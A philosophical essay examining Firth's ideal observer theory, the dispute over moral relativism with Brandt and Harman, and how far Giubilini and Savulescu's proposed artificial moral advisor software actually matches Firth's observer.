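# Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor and Firth's ideal observer theory

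## Firth's ideal observer and the early dispute over relativism, 1952 to 1978

Ideal observer theory is a position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral statements mean, whether they can be true and how anyone could know them. It holds that an act is right or wrong because of how an imagined being, the ideal observer, would react to it under ideal conditions. Roderick Firth gave the theory its best-known modern form in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu later modeled the artificial moral advisor, their proposed software for people facing moral choices, on Firth's observer.

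The idea goes back to the eighteenth century, when Adam Smith wrote of an "impartial spectator". Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, explains how, on Smith's account, people come to imagine one. They learn to see themselves through the eyes of others, find that actual bystanders are misinformed or have a stake in the matter, and picture a fairer judge instead. Unlike Smith's spectator, Firth's observer is not much like an ordinary human being, and many of the later objections concern that difference.

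The theory appeals to philosophers who want to avoid the problems of two other views. Moral realists, who believe that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, must explain what such facts are and how people detect them. Philosophers who tie "right" to the speaker's own feelings avoid that problem, but they struggle to explain how the speaker could ever be mistaken. If rightness depends on the reactions of a judge better placed than any real person, real people can be wrong even if there are no independent moral facts. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall 2006) reproduces a list of the theory's merits that the American philosopher Richard Brandt, Firth's main early critic, drew up in 1955. Brandt credited the theory with explaining why feelings and sympathies have a proper place in moral reflection, and why people making a decision value advice from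 someone knowledgeable, impartial and consistent.

### The definition and the six traits

Firth wanted to explain what moral words mean. In the formula that Ben-Moshe quotes from him, to call something right (or wrong, or good) is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The reaction is most naturally approval, but it has to be a state that a psychologist could describe without using moral terms. Jaśtal (2007), in *Teoria idealnego obserwatora a problem relatywizmu*, a Polish study of the theory, points out that a definition of "right" is circular if it mentions reactions already identified as moral. For the same reason, Firth could not describe the observer as a good judge or as someone who knows right from wrong. He instead listed six traits, which are idealised versions of what people expect of anyone whose moral judgment they trust.

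The observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts. His knowledge can't include ethical facts, or he would already have the answer that his reactions are supposed to settle. He must know everything else, even facts with no apparent bearing on the case, for a reason that Campbell (2018) quotes from Firth in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*. On Firth's analysis, to say that a fact is irrelevant to the wrongness of an act is to say that the observer would react to the act in the same way whether or not he knew the fact. It would therefore be circular to define the observer as someone who knows all the relevant facts. Omniscience ensures that he knows them without the definition having to specify which facts are relevant.

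A person can know a fact without having it vividly in mind, so Firth also made the observer omnipercipient, meaning that he can picture all the facts, and the consequences of every possible act, at once and as clearly as if he were perceiving them. Firth noted that moralists have blamed many crimes on a lack of imagination, and that people might treat strangers more like brothers if they could imagine a stranger's joys and sorrows as vividly as a brother's. Campbell doubts that imagination would have this effect, since a vindictive observer would only learn from it how to hurt people better. He is right about imagination alone, but the observer's other traits exclude personal spite, though only his normality could exclude malice towards everybody.

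Jaśtal sets out Firth's definition of "disinterested". A property is "essentially particular" if nobody can define it without a proper name or a word such as "I" or "this". A person has a particular interest in something if he wants it, believes that it has such a property, and would want it less, or not at all, without that belief. A mother who wants the prize to go to one child because the child is hers has a particular interest, but a teacher who wants it to go to the hardest-working pupil, whoever that may be, does not. The disinterested observer has no particular interests. Jaśtal reports an objection from the British philosopher Jonathan Harrison, who asked in 1971 why the observer should treat two cases alike when they differ only in who is involved. That looks like a moral question, which on Firth's theory only the observer's reactions can answer, but Firth seems to have already built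 one answer into the observer.

Firth calls his observer "dispassionate" in a narrow sense. By his definition, which Jaśtal quotes in Polish translation, the observer cannot feel jealousy, selfishness, personal hatred or other emotions towards particular individuals as such. He can still feel distress at suffering, whoever the sufferer is, and an observer with no emotions at all could hardly supply the reactions that the analysis needs. Firth declined to add love and compassion to the observer's defining traits. Campbell quotes him as saying that adding them would not be a logical mistake, but he thought they help a judge, as a judge, only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them, which his observer already has. Rankin's *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory* (2010) argues that the judge should be passionate rather than dispassionate, because passion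 motivates action and keeps moral decisions within human grasp. Her direct target is a later variant by Harrison, and her objection is weaker against Firth's own definition, which excludes only one class of passions.

Consistency matters because an observer who approved of an act one day and condemned it the next could not settle whether the act was right. Brandt noted that people discard their past moral opinions when they find them inconsistent.

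The observer is otherwise a normal human being. He needs ordinary human psychology because knowledge and impartiality alone do not make anyone approve or disapprove of anything. But being normal in this way is hard to reconcile with omniscience. Ben-Moshe quotes Firth's own remark that any plausible description of the observer will be "a partial description of God". Brandt objected, as Jaśtal reports, that a being who knows everything can never be surprised, disappointed or anxious, so his emotional life would be unlike any human one.

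### What Firth meant by "absolutist"

The "absolutism" in Firth's title refers to an analysis of moral statements that contains no egocentric terms, open or hidden. Egocentric terms are words such as "I", "now" or "this", whose reference shifts with the speaker. Firth called an analysis relativist if it cannot do without them. Absolutism in this sense has nothing to do with strict rules or a refusal of exceptions. "Any ideal observer would react in this way" is absolutist because it concerns the same class of beings whoever says it.

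Firth attached four more labels to the theory. It is dispositional because it holds that an act is right if it would draw a certain reaction from an ideal observer, whether or not one exists, just as sugar is soluble even if it is never put in water. It is relational because it defines rightness by the act's relation to a possible mind, not as a quality of the act alone. It is empirical because the observer's traits and reaction are psychological, so experience bears on claims about them. Firth also called it objectivist because a statement about what an observer would feel can be true even if no minds exist. Other philosophers call any theory that defines moral terms by attitudes, even hypothetical ones, "subjectivist", and so apply that label to Firth, but they differ from him here only in terminology.

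### Brandt's "I" and the exchange of 1955

In *Hopi Ethics* (1954), a study of the moral thinking of the Hopi people in Arizona, Brandt proposed an analysis close to Firth's. On his formula, "it would be wrong to do X" means that I would feel obligated not to do X if I were normal, impartial and fully informed. According to Harman's *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), Brandt offered the formula for a Hopi word, *ka-anta*, which he took to be roughly equivalent to "wrong", and he abandoned it in *Ethical Theory* (1959).

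Brandt's conditions are much like Firth's, but the two analyses differ over whom people are talking about when they call something "wrong". On Firth's analysis, two speakers are talking about the same observers, while on Brandt's each is talking about an improved version of himself or herself. This would make no practical difference if all improved selves reacted alike, but Brandt doubted that they would. He pointed to ethnological and psychological research which, as he read it, shows that people from different cultures can agree on the facts, have no personal stake in a case and still disagree about what to approve or condemn.

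According to Jaśtal, Firth replied that no such research could establish the point, because nobody can rule out that gaps in knowledge, personal interest and a failure to understand other people are enough to explain the moral differences that ethnologists record. This is a fair answer to the evidence, but it doesn't support Firth's theory. No living person meets the observer's conditions, so no survey of living people can show that observers would agree either. Jaśtal also discusses the fear of death and suffering, a hard case he takes from the philosopher Włodzimierz Galewicz. A humanlike observer must have some of this fear, and how much he has will affect his reactions. But deciding how much he should have requires a view on how bad death is compared with pain, which is a moral view. Firth's position requires that full knowledge, imagination and impartiality be enough to remove such differences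 of temperament. Jaśtal finds no decisive argument on either side.

Brandt kept the question open in his later work. Doris and Stich, in *As a Matter of Fact*, describe the "qualified attitudes" of his 1959 book, which are the attitudes people would have if they were impartial, fully and vividly informed, and free of abnormal states such as insanity, fatigue or depression. Brandt acknowledged in the book that much depends on whether everyone's qualified attitudes would converge. If they would not, Firth's formula still does not turn into Brandt's. Not every ideal observer would approve of the disputed act and not every one would condemn it, so under Firth's formula the act is neither right nor wrong. Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe cites, placed the theory that results if ideal observers agree on only some issues between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism.

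Firth and Brandt also argued in 1955 about how much the observer has to know. Brandt thought omniscience was excessive. In Campbell's reconstruction of Brandt's proposal, we start with a disinterested, dispassionate, normal person who has no beliefs, add true beliefs, and count a fact as relevant if learning it changes the person's reaction. Firth answered that the result depends on what the person has already learned. For example, the person might know that a man and a woman are unmarried but not that they are engaged. Learning that the man has married someone else then won't change the person's reaction, because he doesn't know that the man broke a promise, and the test will count a plainly relevant fact as irrelevant.

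Campbell repairs the test by running it through every possible ordering of the facts and counting a fact as relevant if it makes a difference in at least one. His example is a husband who gives his wife lilies, which make her smile and laugh. Either effect might be enough for the observer to favour the gift, so removing knowledge of the smile may change nothing while knowledge of the laugh remains. If knowledge of the laugh is removed first, removing knowledge of the smile does make a difference. There may be infinitely many orderings, which Campbell accepts because he wants to define relevance, not provide a procedure for anyone to carry out. If this repair works, Firth's argument for omniscience fails and the observer can know less than everything, but the repair doesn't show that two such observers would agree.

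### Harman's three relativisms and the lost disagreement

By the 1970s "relativism" had come to cover several claims, and Harman separated three that Firth's single definition does not distinguish.

*Normative moral relativism* is the view that two people can be subject to different moral demands without a more basic demand on both that explains the difference. The rules to drive on the left in England and on the right in France both follow from one principle, to drive on the side set by law and custom, so they are not an example. Harman's example is cruelty to animals. He thinks typical middle-class Americans are subject to a demand not to cause animals needless suffering, whereas the Hopi, as Brandt described them, did not accept so strong a demand, and this was not because they were ignorant or irrational.

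*Moral judgment relativism* is the claim that the meaning of a moral judgment includes an implicit reference to the speaker, a group or a set of standards, much as "George is tall" can mean "tall for a man" or "tall for a basketball player". Firth used "relativism" for one form of this claim.

*Meta-ethical relativism* is a claim about correctness: two judgments of the same case can truly conflict and both be right.

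Someone who uses Brandt's formula is committed only to moral judgment relativism. Harman observes that such a person can deny that truly conflicting judgments are ever both right, and can also believe that, as an ideal observer, he would apply the same basic principles to everyone.

The formula still faces an objection, which Harman takes from Charles Stevenson, who held that moral judgments express attitudes and not beliefs. Suppose one woman says abortion is wrong and another says it is not. On Brandt's analysis, the first means that, if she met his three conditions, she would feel an obligation to avoid abortion in certain circumstances. The second means that she herself, if she met the same conditions, would feel no such obligation. Both statements can be true, so the women have not contradicted each other. But they think they disagree, and if they are using words normally, they surely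 do.

Harman, who was inclined to accept all three relativisms, thought relativists could partly answer the objection. A relativist who says simply that something is wrong presupposes that the listener and the person whose act is in question share the relevant morality. Two relativists who argue about abortion therefore mean to contradict each other, and they do if the presupposition holds. If they discover that their moralities differ on the point, they have to stop saying simply that abortion is or isn't wrong. This answer accounts for many ordinary arguments, but not for those between people whose values differ most deeply, where a common standard would matter most.

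On Firth's analysis, the two women disagree in every case, since one asserts something about all ideal observers and the other denies it. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends his theory on this ground, arguing that an analysis can refer to a mind's reactions and still leave moral disputes genuine if it is also absolutist. Showing that the women disagree does not show that either can support her claim.

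### Can anyone know how the observer would react?

Firth's definition does not require an ideal observer to exist, because his statements are conditional, just as sugar is soluble even if it is never put in water. The harder problem is knowing how the observer would react, since nobody can put a case before an omniscient judge and watch, as one can test sugar by putting it in water. Kawall quotes Linda Zagzebski, who finds it hard to imagine being omniscient and omnipercipient, let alone how one would then respond. Kawall also quotes Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who, in discussing Hume, sets out the worry that people cannot even begin to anticipate such a being's reactions.

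Kawall answers that people need only predict the observer's judgments, which they can do without becoming like him, just as a zoologist can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. Firth described what makes acts right and never told anyone to deliberate by imitating the observer, so people can use any method that exposes their biases and fills gaps in their knowledge, including talking with others who notice prejudices they miss in themselves. The observer's view of a white lie could depend on the weather on a distant planet, but Kawall sees no reason to take that possibility seriously. He thinks people can judge reliably in a broad range of cases, though they will sometimes be wrong, as in any other field. Ben-Moshe is sceptical of some of these answers and prefers a standard that people can construct from their own shared experience, as Smith's spectators do.

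The comparison with the bat is weaker than it looks, because zoologists can check their forecasts against bats. Jaśtal notes that people can only extrapolate an ideal observer's reactions from their own, with nothing to check the result against. Kawall's confidence is reasonable for torture, where it is hard to believe that more knowledge would turn horror into approval. On abortion, however, two careful people can correct for bias, learn all they can, and still extrapolate to opposite verdicts, and neither can show that the other has misjudged the observer.

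## From a definition of "right" to a piece of software, 2015 to 2018

The proposal for an artificial moral advisor came from a debate about whether drugs could make people morally better, separate from the one about ideal observers. Still, when two careful people can't settle what an ideal observer would feel, software with more information than either of them might seem able to resolve the disagreement.

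Julian Savulescu, a philosopher at Oxford, had argued that people need "moral enhancement", meaning improvement in how they think, feel and act morally. He thought that human morality evolved in small groups and copes badly with problems such as climate change. Most of the proposed remedies were biomedical, and the evidence for them was mixed. In one experiment the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting, but later experiments indicated that it can also make them treat outsiders worse when that helps their own group. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed software as another means of moral enhancement and called it "moral AI".

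Savulescu and Maslen set aside "strong" moral AI, an artificial agent more virtuous than any human, because people would fear losing control of it and because using it to change behaviour would probably undermine human freedom. Their "weak" version only helps people decide. It has four main roles. The monitor warns users when hunger, tiredness or drink is likely to distort their judgment. The organiser tracks goals users have set themselves, such as giving a share of their income to charity. In a survey they cite, a tenth of respondents said they gave away 10 percent of their income, though their records showed gifts of $200 or less. The prompter asks questions, such as whether the user has promised more to one person than to another. The advisor recommends an act.

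The advisor's users choose values from a list that includes helping others, legality and protecting the environment, and give each a weight from 0 to 1. For each possible act, the software scores how far the act upholds each value, from −1 (fully compromises it) to 1 (fully upholds it), and adjusts the score by the weight. Savulescu and Maslen's sample user gives 1 to not harming others, 0.5 to legality and 0 to the environment. They don't say how the software combines the scores, but if it adds them, an illegal act that fully upholds the value of not harming others gets (1 × 1) + (0.5 × −1) = 0.5, and a legal act that fully compromises that value gets (1 × −1) + (0.5 × 1) = −0.5. The software would then recommend the illegal act, regardless of either act's effect on the environment.

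Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, objected that software tied this closely to its users' values can't improve people whose values are the problem. His example is John, a racist who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and doesn't report it. John might give justice and benevolence the maximum weight, and the software might then advise him to report the officer. Klincewicz expects John to ignore the advice because he thinks Chinese people don't count in such cases. But the advice in this example is already right, so putting better values into the software wouldn't obviously help. Klincewicz's remedy is software that argues with its users from moral theories such as utilitarianism. He hopes that people's sometimes excessive trust in machines will make them listen.

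### Three failings and a restaurant

Savulescu and Maslen's argument is based on evolutionary psychology and does not use Firth's theory. The next paper, Giubilini and Savulescu's *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017), developed the advisor role and presented the result, the AMA, as a version of Firth's ideal observer. *Philosophy and Technology* accepted the paper in March 2016 and published it online in December 2017.

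Giubilini and Savulescu start from the premise that people often fall short of their own moral standards. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of, or where the rubbish from the nearest bin goes. They sort such failures into three kinds. As processors of information, people miss facts or misjudge them. Fear of an outcome makes it seem more likely than it is. As moral judges, people drift from principles they sincerely hold, as when racist intuitions distort the judgments of committed egalitarians. As moral agents, they judge well but don't act on it. Low blood sugar, for example, can make a person who opposes violence aggressive. Governments fail in similar ways. Outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which sicken and kill more people, did not.

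Giubilini and Savulescu's main example of the AMA at work is a diner who cares about animal welfare and wants somewhere to eat. On her own she may well choose badly, because research they cite found that a restaurant's name or the colour of its sign can mislead people into thinking it fits their health or ethical goals. The AMA would follow the same four steps as an ordinary restaurant app.

First, the AMA takes in information: where the restaurants are, what they serve and how their suppliers treat animals. Then it models this information by the diner's criteria, organizing the menus and supplier records to show how the restaurants differ in their treatment of animals. Next, it performs the task of finding the restaurants that fit her instructions. Last, it outputs a ranking, which might put a vegetarian restaurant first, then one that serves only meat from non-intensive farms, then the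 others in order of how nearly they meet her standard. If she can't state her standard, the AMA can derive rules from her answers to questions about what she considers right in various circumstances, and store them for later. It could also take her partner's values into account when she books a table for two.

Giubilini and Savulescu say that this is the same type of operation as finding a cheap restaurant nearby. But animal welfare, unlike price and distance, has no standard unit. A vegetarian restaurant might buy eggs from caged hens while the place next door serves free-range beef. Someone has to decide which is better for animals before the AMA can rank them, and a user who tells it "I care about animal welfare" has not decided that. The Humane Eating Project, an American group whose app Giubilini and Savulescu cite as an early example of the technology, counted vegan, vegetarian and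 humanely raised meat dishes alike as "sustainable", so it had already made a judgment for its users. Savulescu and Maslen's earlier scheme has the same difficulty, because the user sets the weights but the software works out how far each act upholds a value. Asking the diner more questions would help, but with each answer she would do some of the work meant for the software.

### Firth's traits in software

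Giubilini and Savulescu go through Firth's list of traits and say what becomes of each in the AMA. They drop omniscience first. Firth had kept any test of relevance out of his definition, but software that has to give timely advice can't search without limit, so the AMA uses its user's values to decide what information is relevant. The diner's AMA looks up farming methods, for example, while a strict utilitarian's would calculate only the expected utility of each option, which is the value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

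This makes the search manageable but creates a problem that Giubilini and Savulescu don't discuss. A fact can matter to people before they have thought to ask about it. A diner who has asked only about farms might be appalled to learn how the animals travel to slaughter, but her AMA has no instruction to find out. The journey is relevant by the test that Brandt proposed and Campbell repaired, because learning about it would change her reaction. The AMA would treat it as irrelevant until she or a programmer thought of it. Giubilini and Savulescu want the AMA to offer users a range of ethical criteria to choose from, which would cover the concerns its designers had foreseen.

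Giubilini and Savulescu say little about omnipercipience as a separate trait. In the AMA it amounts to the capacity to process all the selected data together. Vivid imagination mattered in Firth's observer because it could sway his reactions, but the AMA has no reactions. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the AMA could use personal stories, media or games to engage its users' empathy, but then the users would have to do the imagining, and they can picture no more at once than anyone else.

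The AMA is also disinterested, unless its user tells it to favour someone. It is consistent in that the same criteria, applied to the same facts and the same kind of request, always produce the same advice. Giubilini and Savulescu call this a practical implication of Firth's notion of consistency. This requirement is easy to satisfy, since a program that always recommended the nearest restaurant would meet it. It also allows the changes of mind that Firth wanted to exclude. A diner who enters strict criteria on Monday and lax ones on Friday can get opposite verdicts on the same steakhouse, even when the AMA works correctly.

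Firth's last requirement was that the observer be a normal human being in all other respects. The AMA isn't a person, so Giubilini and Savulescu apply the requirement to the human and the software together. Normal people use the AMA, so the combined system is normal in every respect that the user hasn't handed over to the machine. This keeps the word "normal" but separates the observer's knowledge from the psychology that was meant to react to it. The software holds the facts, and the user, who has the feelings, receives only a recommendation or a ranked list. Her reaction to a list of restaurants isn't the one she would have if she could see inside every barn that supplies them.

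### Whether software can do the work of emotion

Giubilini and Savulescu defend dispassion at greater length than any other trait. The AMA would be unaffected by any emotion, including love and compassion. They say this makes it exactly like Firth's observer, but Firth defines dispassion narrowly, so his observer could still feel compassion while having no favourites. Giubilini and Savulescu themselves note, earlier in the paper, that an observer who "reacts" seems to need feelings, at least a feeling of approval.

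Giubilini and Savulescu therefore have to answer a stronger objection than Firth did, that emotion is essential to morality. They reply that the functions emotion performs are what matter, rather than emotion itself, and that software could perform some of these functions better.

Emotion can stand in for reasoning. People rarely have time to calculate, so they let a quick feeling of fear or liking decide. The AMA would do the calculation instead. Emotion also directs attention. Disgust can alert people to antisocial behaviour, such as heavy drinking in public, before they have thought about it, but it also leads some people to condemn gay sex, even though their disgust need not be a response to anything morally relevant. The AMA would point out the morally relevant features of a situation without the prejudice.

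The argument is persuasive for the first function wherever there is something to calculate, such as the likely spread of a disease. It is weaker for attention, because the AMA selects what is relevant by its user's existing standards. A diner who has never entered a criterion about waiters might still feel uneasy at the way a manager speaks to one, and that unease could lead her to form a criterion. *AI Moral Enhancement* raises a more basic doubt about more ambitious plans to replace human moral judgment. It suggests that emotions may be the mechanism of people's moral responses, in which case it is unclear what morality would be without emotion.

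Giubilini and Savulescu accept that two other functions of emotion are different. On a view that goes back to David Hume, to believe that something is wrong is to disapprove of it, and disapproval is a feeling. If so, users need emotion to endorse the AMA's advice at all, and Giubilini and Savulescu admit that the AMA cannot replace it there. The other function is to motivate people to act on their judgments, for which they consider emotion indispensable. They cite patients with brain damage who still know how they ought to behave but, without sympathy, shame or guilt, no longer behave that way.

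For these two functions they offer aids instead of a substitute. Sensors in clothing, like those engineers had designed for elderly care, could warn users when they were in a state likely to distort their decisions. Contact lenses that measure blood sugar, which Google was then developing for diabetics, could prompt users to postpone an argument. Users might also learn to alter their own brain activity by watching a display of it, a technique called neurofeedback, though Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that research on it was at an early stage. Such warnings may help someone who has lost her temper, but not someone who understands the advice and doesn't care, so of the three failings that motivate the proposal, the AMA is least able to cure failure to act.

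### From judge to instrument

Giubilini and Savulescu introduce the AMA as a reply to an old complaint against Firth, that no human can be an ideal observer. They argue that software could at least bring people closer to being one. But Firth's definition doesn't require anyone to fit it, so the complaint doesn't show a need for a machine.

The two also relate differently to what is right. As Kawall stresses of ideal observers generally, Firth's observer makes acts right by approving of them, rather than just detecting a rightness they already have. The AMA, which has no approval to give, takes a standard from outside and works out which option best meets it. Its advice is therefore conditional, as Giubilini and Savulescu themselves say: if these are your principles, then you ought to do this.

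If the AMA sends the diner to a restaurant that secretly buys from intensive farms, its advice is wrong, and she can prove it by checking the supplier against her own criterion. Firth's observer cannot make this kind of mistake, because his reaction defines what is right.

A closer model for the AMA is the moral expert described by the philosopher Peter Singer in 1972, whom Giubilini and Savulescu also cite. To decide whether to eat meat, Singer's expert gathers evidence about animals' capacity to suffer, farming methods, human health and the food supply, then combines it with whatever moral views he holds. Giubilini and Savulescu say software could do this more efficiently and reliably. Their claim is about carrying out a task, so it could be true even if Firth was wrong about the meaning of "right".

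Yet they conclude that the AMA "would meet the requirements set by the ideal observer theory". Judging by the text of their paper alone, the differences they list do not support this. They say that the AMA lacks omniscience and is not absolutist in Firth's sense. They make its disinterest depend on its instructions, and it is normal only when they count the user as part of it. Their abstract is more careful and claims a likeness in just three traits: disinterest, dispassion and consistency. The stronger claim reappears in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, a later paper on building an advisor from several language models, which lists the same three traits but still describes the AMA as implementing Firth's theory.

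It is easier to defend the more modest claim that an artificial adviser with some of the qualities of an ideal observer may be worth listening to, since Brandt's point about why people value knowledgeable, impartial and consistent advice applies to software too. Its diligence would make it a better guide to the diner's standard than she is, but would not improve the standard.

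## Why the adviser takes its ends from the user

Giubilini and Savulescu deliberately leave the user's standard unchanged. The AMA would favour no person or course of action over another "unless specifically instructed to do so", and they add that such an instruction would not make it any less ideal. An egoist could therefore tell it to rank every option by how much he stands to gain. The AMA would be working as designed, even though its ranking would not fit definitions of morality based on disinterest.

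This is possible because applying a rule impartially is different from having an impartial rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) takes the distinction from the philosopher Brad Hooker. On his account, people fail to apply a rule impartially when favouritism leads them to depart from the distinctions that are decisive under the rule. A rule that parents must look after their own children requires them to favour certain people, yet a judge can apply it impartially to every family. Hooker would decide separately, from an impartial standpoint, whether the rule is a good one. The AMA is impartial only in how it applies its user's criteria. Such impartiality can amount to very little. In the encyclopedia's extreme example, a serial killer who chooses victims for their resemblance to a celebrity may be entirely impartial about their jobs and religions.

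Firth's observer is impartial about ends too. He has no particular interests, and his reactions determine which ends are worth serving. He may still approve of a mother who puts her own children first, provided that he would approve of any mother who did the same. The AMA would serve both the mother and an egoist, because each has given it an instruction.

### Relevance, autonomy and Brandt's remark

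Part of the case for letting users set the ends is practical. The AMA needs a test for which facts are relevant, and Giubilini and Savulescu take it from each user's values. Unlike Firth, they aren't defining "right", so any workable test will do. But a single list of relevant matters for all users, such as injury, deception and broken promises, would make the AMA's search for facts equally manageable, so the need for a test doesn't show that the user has to supply it.

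Autonomy is a stronger reason. Giubilini and Savulescu say that the AMA must be relativist to respect people's autonomy as moral judges and agents while improving their judgment. That claim is too strong, because people take advice from priests, doctors and friends who answer from their own convictions, and they remain free to ignore it. Giving users control of the ends does help them live by principles they have chosen. That help is worth less in another version of the AMA that the paper describes, in which a Catholic expert enters the criteria for people who want to be good Catholics but don't know which principles apply in different circumstances. These users choose a tradition but leave the choice of principles to the expert.

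The appeal to autonomy is a moral claim that doesn't depend on the user's principles. Someone who believes that people should obey their elders may see nothing good in software that defers to each individual. If the AMA should respect his autonomy anyway, at least one moral consideration holds whatever he believes. Autonomy can therefore be a reason for the AMA to take its ends from users, but it doesn't support the view that moral truth varies from user to user.

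Giubilini and Savulescu also borrow a remark that Brandt made in 1955. He wrote that a relativist version of Firth's analysis would keep most of its other characteristics, since it would still be relational, dispositional, empirical and objectivist. But Brandt was discussing what moral statements mean. His own relativist formula first makes the speaker impartial, so a selfish speaker's selfishness doesn't affect the verdict, but the AMA treats selfishness as an instruction. The four labels also don't all apply to software. The AMA has no reactions, so it can't be dispositional in Firth's sense. Even if all four did apply, Brandt's remark would show only that Firth's theory loses little by becoming relativist, whereas Giubilini and Savulescu conclude that the relativist AMA may be preferable to Firth's observer. Firth himself is unlikely to have thought the loss small, since he put absolutism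 in his title.

### From "if these are your principles" to "you ought"

According to Giubilini and Savulescu, anything the AMA says in the form "you ought to do x" can be rephrased as "if these are your principles then you ought to do x". They think the reference to the user's principles makes the advice egocentric, and therefore relativist in Firth's sense. But the advice isn't relativist by Firth's own test, because the conditional can be stated without egocentric terms. "If your principle is to reduce animal suffering, you ought to eat at the vegetarian restaurant" means the same as "anyone whose principle is to reduce animal suffering ought to eat there". Harman similarly points out that "stealing is wrong" is equivalent to "my stealing is wrong and so is everyone else's", but that the "my" doesn't make the judgment egocentric.

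An absolutist can therefore accept all of the AMA's advice. He can agree that an act best serves a principle and still think the principle a bad one. People already say what a morality requires without accepting it. In an example of Harman's, a speaker says that "as a Christian" the listener ought to turn the other cheek, then adds that he himself proposes to strike back. The AMA would be in the same position as this speaker with every user, since it accepts no morality at all.

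The relativist label fits the AMA's advice when it is given in shorthand. If the screen shows only "you ought to go there" and the user's principles stay in the settings, the sentence is incomplete, just as "George is tall" is incomplete without a comparison group. This is what Harman calls moral judgment relativism, and accepting it does not commit anyone to the other two kinds of relativism he distinguishes. The AMA is relativist about the principles it takes from users and about how its advice should be read, but not about moral truth.

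A user who holds the principles will naturally want to drop the "if" and conclude that she ought to do x. Silk (2014) examines this step in *Why 'Ought' Detaches*. If you want to go to the Hancock Building in Chicago, you ought to take Michigan Avenue; you do want to go there; so you ought to take Michigan Avenue. That argument sounds fine, but one of the same form leads to the conclusion that a man who wants to torture innocent people in the medieval manner ought to use thumbscrews. Silk's solution is that "ought" ranks options by a standard that the context supplies, which in these conditionals is the person's goal. The argument is valid if the conclusion keeps that standard and means only that thumbscrews are best given what this man wants, but invalid if the conclusion switches to a moral standard, as listeners tend to assume it does when the subject is torture.

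The switch is harder to notice when the goal is respectable. In another of Silk's examples, someone who wants to be a decent person ought to help the poor. That conclusion is also true as a moral claim, so the argument seems to have proved it, but the duty to help the poor doesn't come from anyone's wish to be decent. Much of the AMA's advice would be like this. A diner told that she ought to avoid a steakhouse will take it as a moral verdict, and the verdict may be correct, but the software has worked out only what suits the aims she entered. Silk finds it plausible that people's goals usually give them some reason to act. If so, the advice gives her some reason to avoid the steakhouse but doesn't settle whether she ought to.

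The AMA's advice may not even settle what the user ought to do given her goals. Silk imagines a visitor who wants to see both the Hancock Building and the baseball stadium Wrigley Field. If the conversation is about the stadium, the visitor ought to take Clark Street to get there, even though he also wants to see the Hancock Building. Similarly, a diner who has entered only animal welfare as a criterion may care just as much about what the waiters earn. The AMA's advice holds for the criteria she has entered, which may not include all her principles.

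Even on Harman's relativism, a person's principles don't by themselves determine what she morally ought to do. Harman holds that a moral demand applies to her only if she accepts it, or fails to accept it only because of ignorance, poor reasoning or a mental defect such as confusion. Her accepting a demand isn't enough to make it apply, because it may not be rational for her to accept it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) distinguishes what would make a person's attitudes and actions cohere from what she has reason to do. People who ask for advice usually want to know what they have reason to do. The AMA tells them something closer to what would cohere, but it also corrects their factual mistakes. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes petrol for gin. Pouring the petrol would cohere with his beliefs, but an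 AMA that could identify the liquid would warn him. In another example, a madman wants a nuclear war above all else and knows which button will start one, so the AMA would have no factual mistake to correct.

The safest reading of the advice is that it gives the user a choice. On the wide-scope view, a person who intends an end and believes that it requires a certain means must intend the means, give up the end or revise the belief. A ruler who thinks he can stay in power only by killing his rival doesn't have to kill him, since he can stop trying to stay in power. Silk denies that ordinary "if you want" sentences express this requirement, but he allows that it may exist. On this reading, the AMA shows its user that she can't consistently hold these principles, accept these facts and refuse to do x, but she still has to decide which of them to change.

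### Two officials and one quarantine

Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that an AMA could advise policy makers during a disease outbreak. Suppose two officials in the same city ask their AMAs whether to impose a quarantine. One official has told his to put saving lives first. The other has told hers that nobody should lose their liberty while any alternative might work. His AMA recommends the quarantine, and hers advises against it. The recommendations don't conflict, because both officials can accept that the quarantine is the better option by his priorities and the worse one by hers.

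The officials still disagree, because the city can't both impose a quarantine and not impose one. Suppose each drops the condition, and he says "we ought to impose a quarantine" while she says "we ought not to". On Firth's analysis, they now contradict each other about how any ideal observer would react. On Harman's, they contradict each other only if they share the relevant morality. Neither analysis enables the AMA to determine who is right.

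The AMAs may not even give the officials the same facts, since Giubilini and Savulescu expect users with different criteria to need different information. His might give mainly infection rates, and hers mainly alternatives to confinement. Each official could also run the question under the other's settings. This would help them see how much they disagree about the disease and how much about the importance of liberty, though it wouldn't resolve their disagreement about liberty.

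### Filters and the first step away from relativism

Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that software that takes its ends from the user would work equally well for a saint and a psychopath. They propose building in "moral filters", basic constraints chosen with the help of a pool of moral experts. For example, the AMA might not give advice on killing people or stealing. Users could pursue whatever ends they liked within these limits.

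The filters don't depend on a theory of moral truth. Giubilini and Savulescu note, citing the philosopher David Wong among others, that even a relativist can think some moralities are better than others. More importantly, people with different values have to live together, and Western societies already enforce respect, tolerance and the protection of life whether or not everyone accepts those principles. Software could do the same. This part of the argument holds, because people can agree on a law against theft without agreeing on whether moral facts exist.

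But the argument supports only a narrow set of filters. Living together requires limits on how people treat one another, and an egoist can stay within those limits while neglecting his friends and giving nothing to charity. The filters would stop the psychopath's worst projects without making the AMA impartial about ends.

It is also unclear whether the filters would apply to the user's criteria or to the adviser's advice. Giubilini and Savulescu describe them as limits on the criteria that users may enter, but their example concerns the advice. If the filters screened only criteria, they would accept a user whose sole criterion is to do the most good, and the adviser might sometimes tell that user to steal medicine. Screening only for advice that breaks the law would miss a user's objectionable wish to live only among people of his own race, since the resulting advice may be a list of houses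 for sale.

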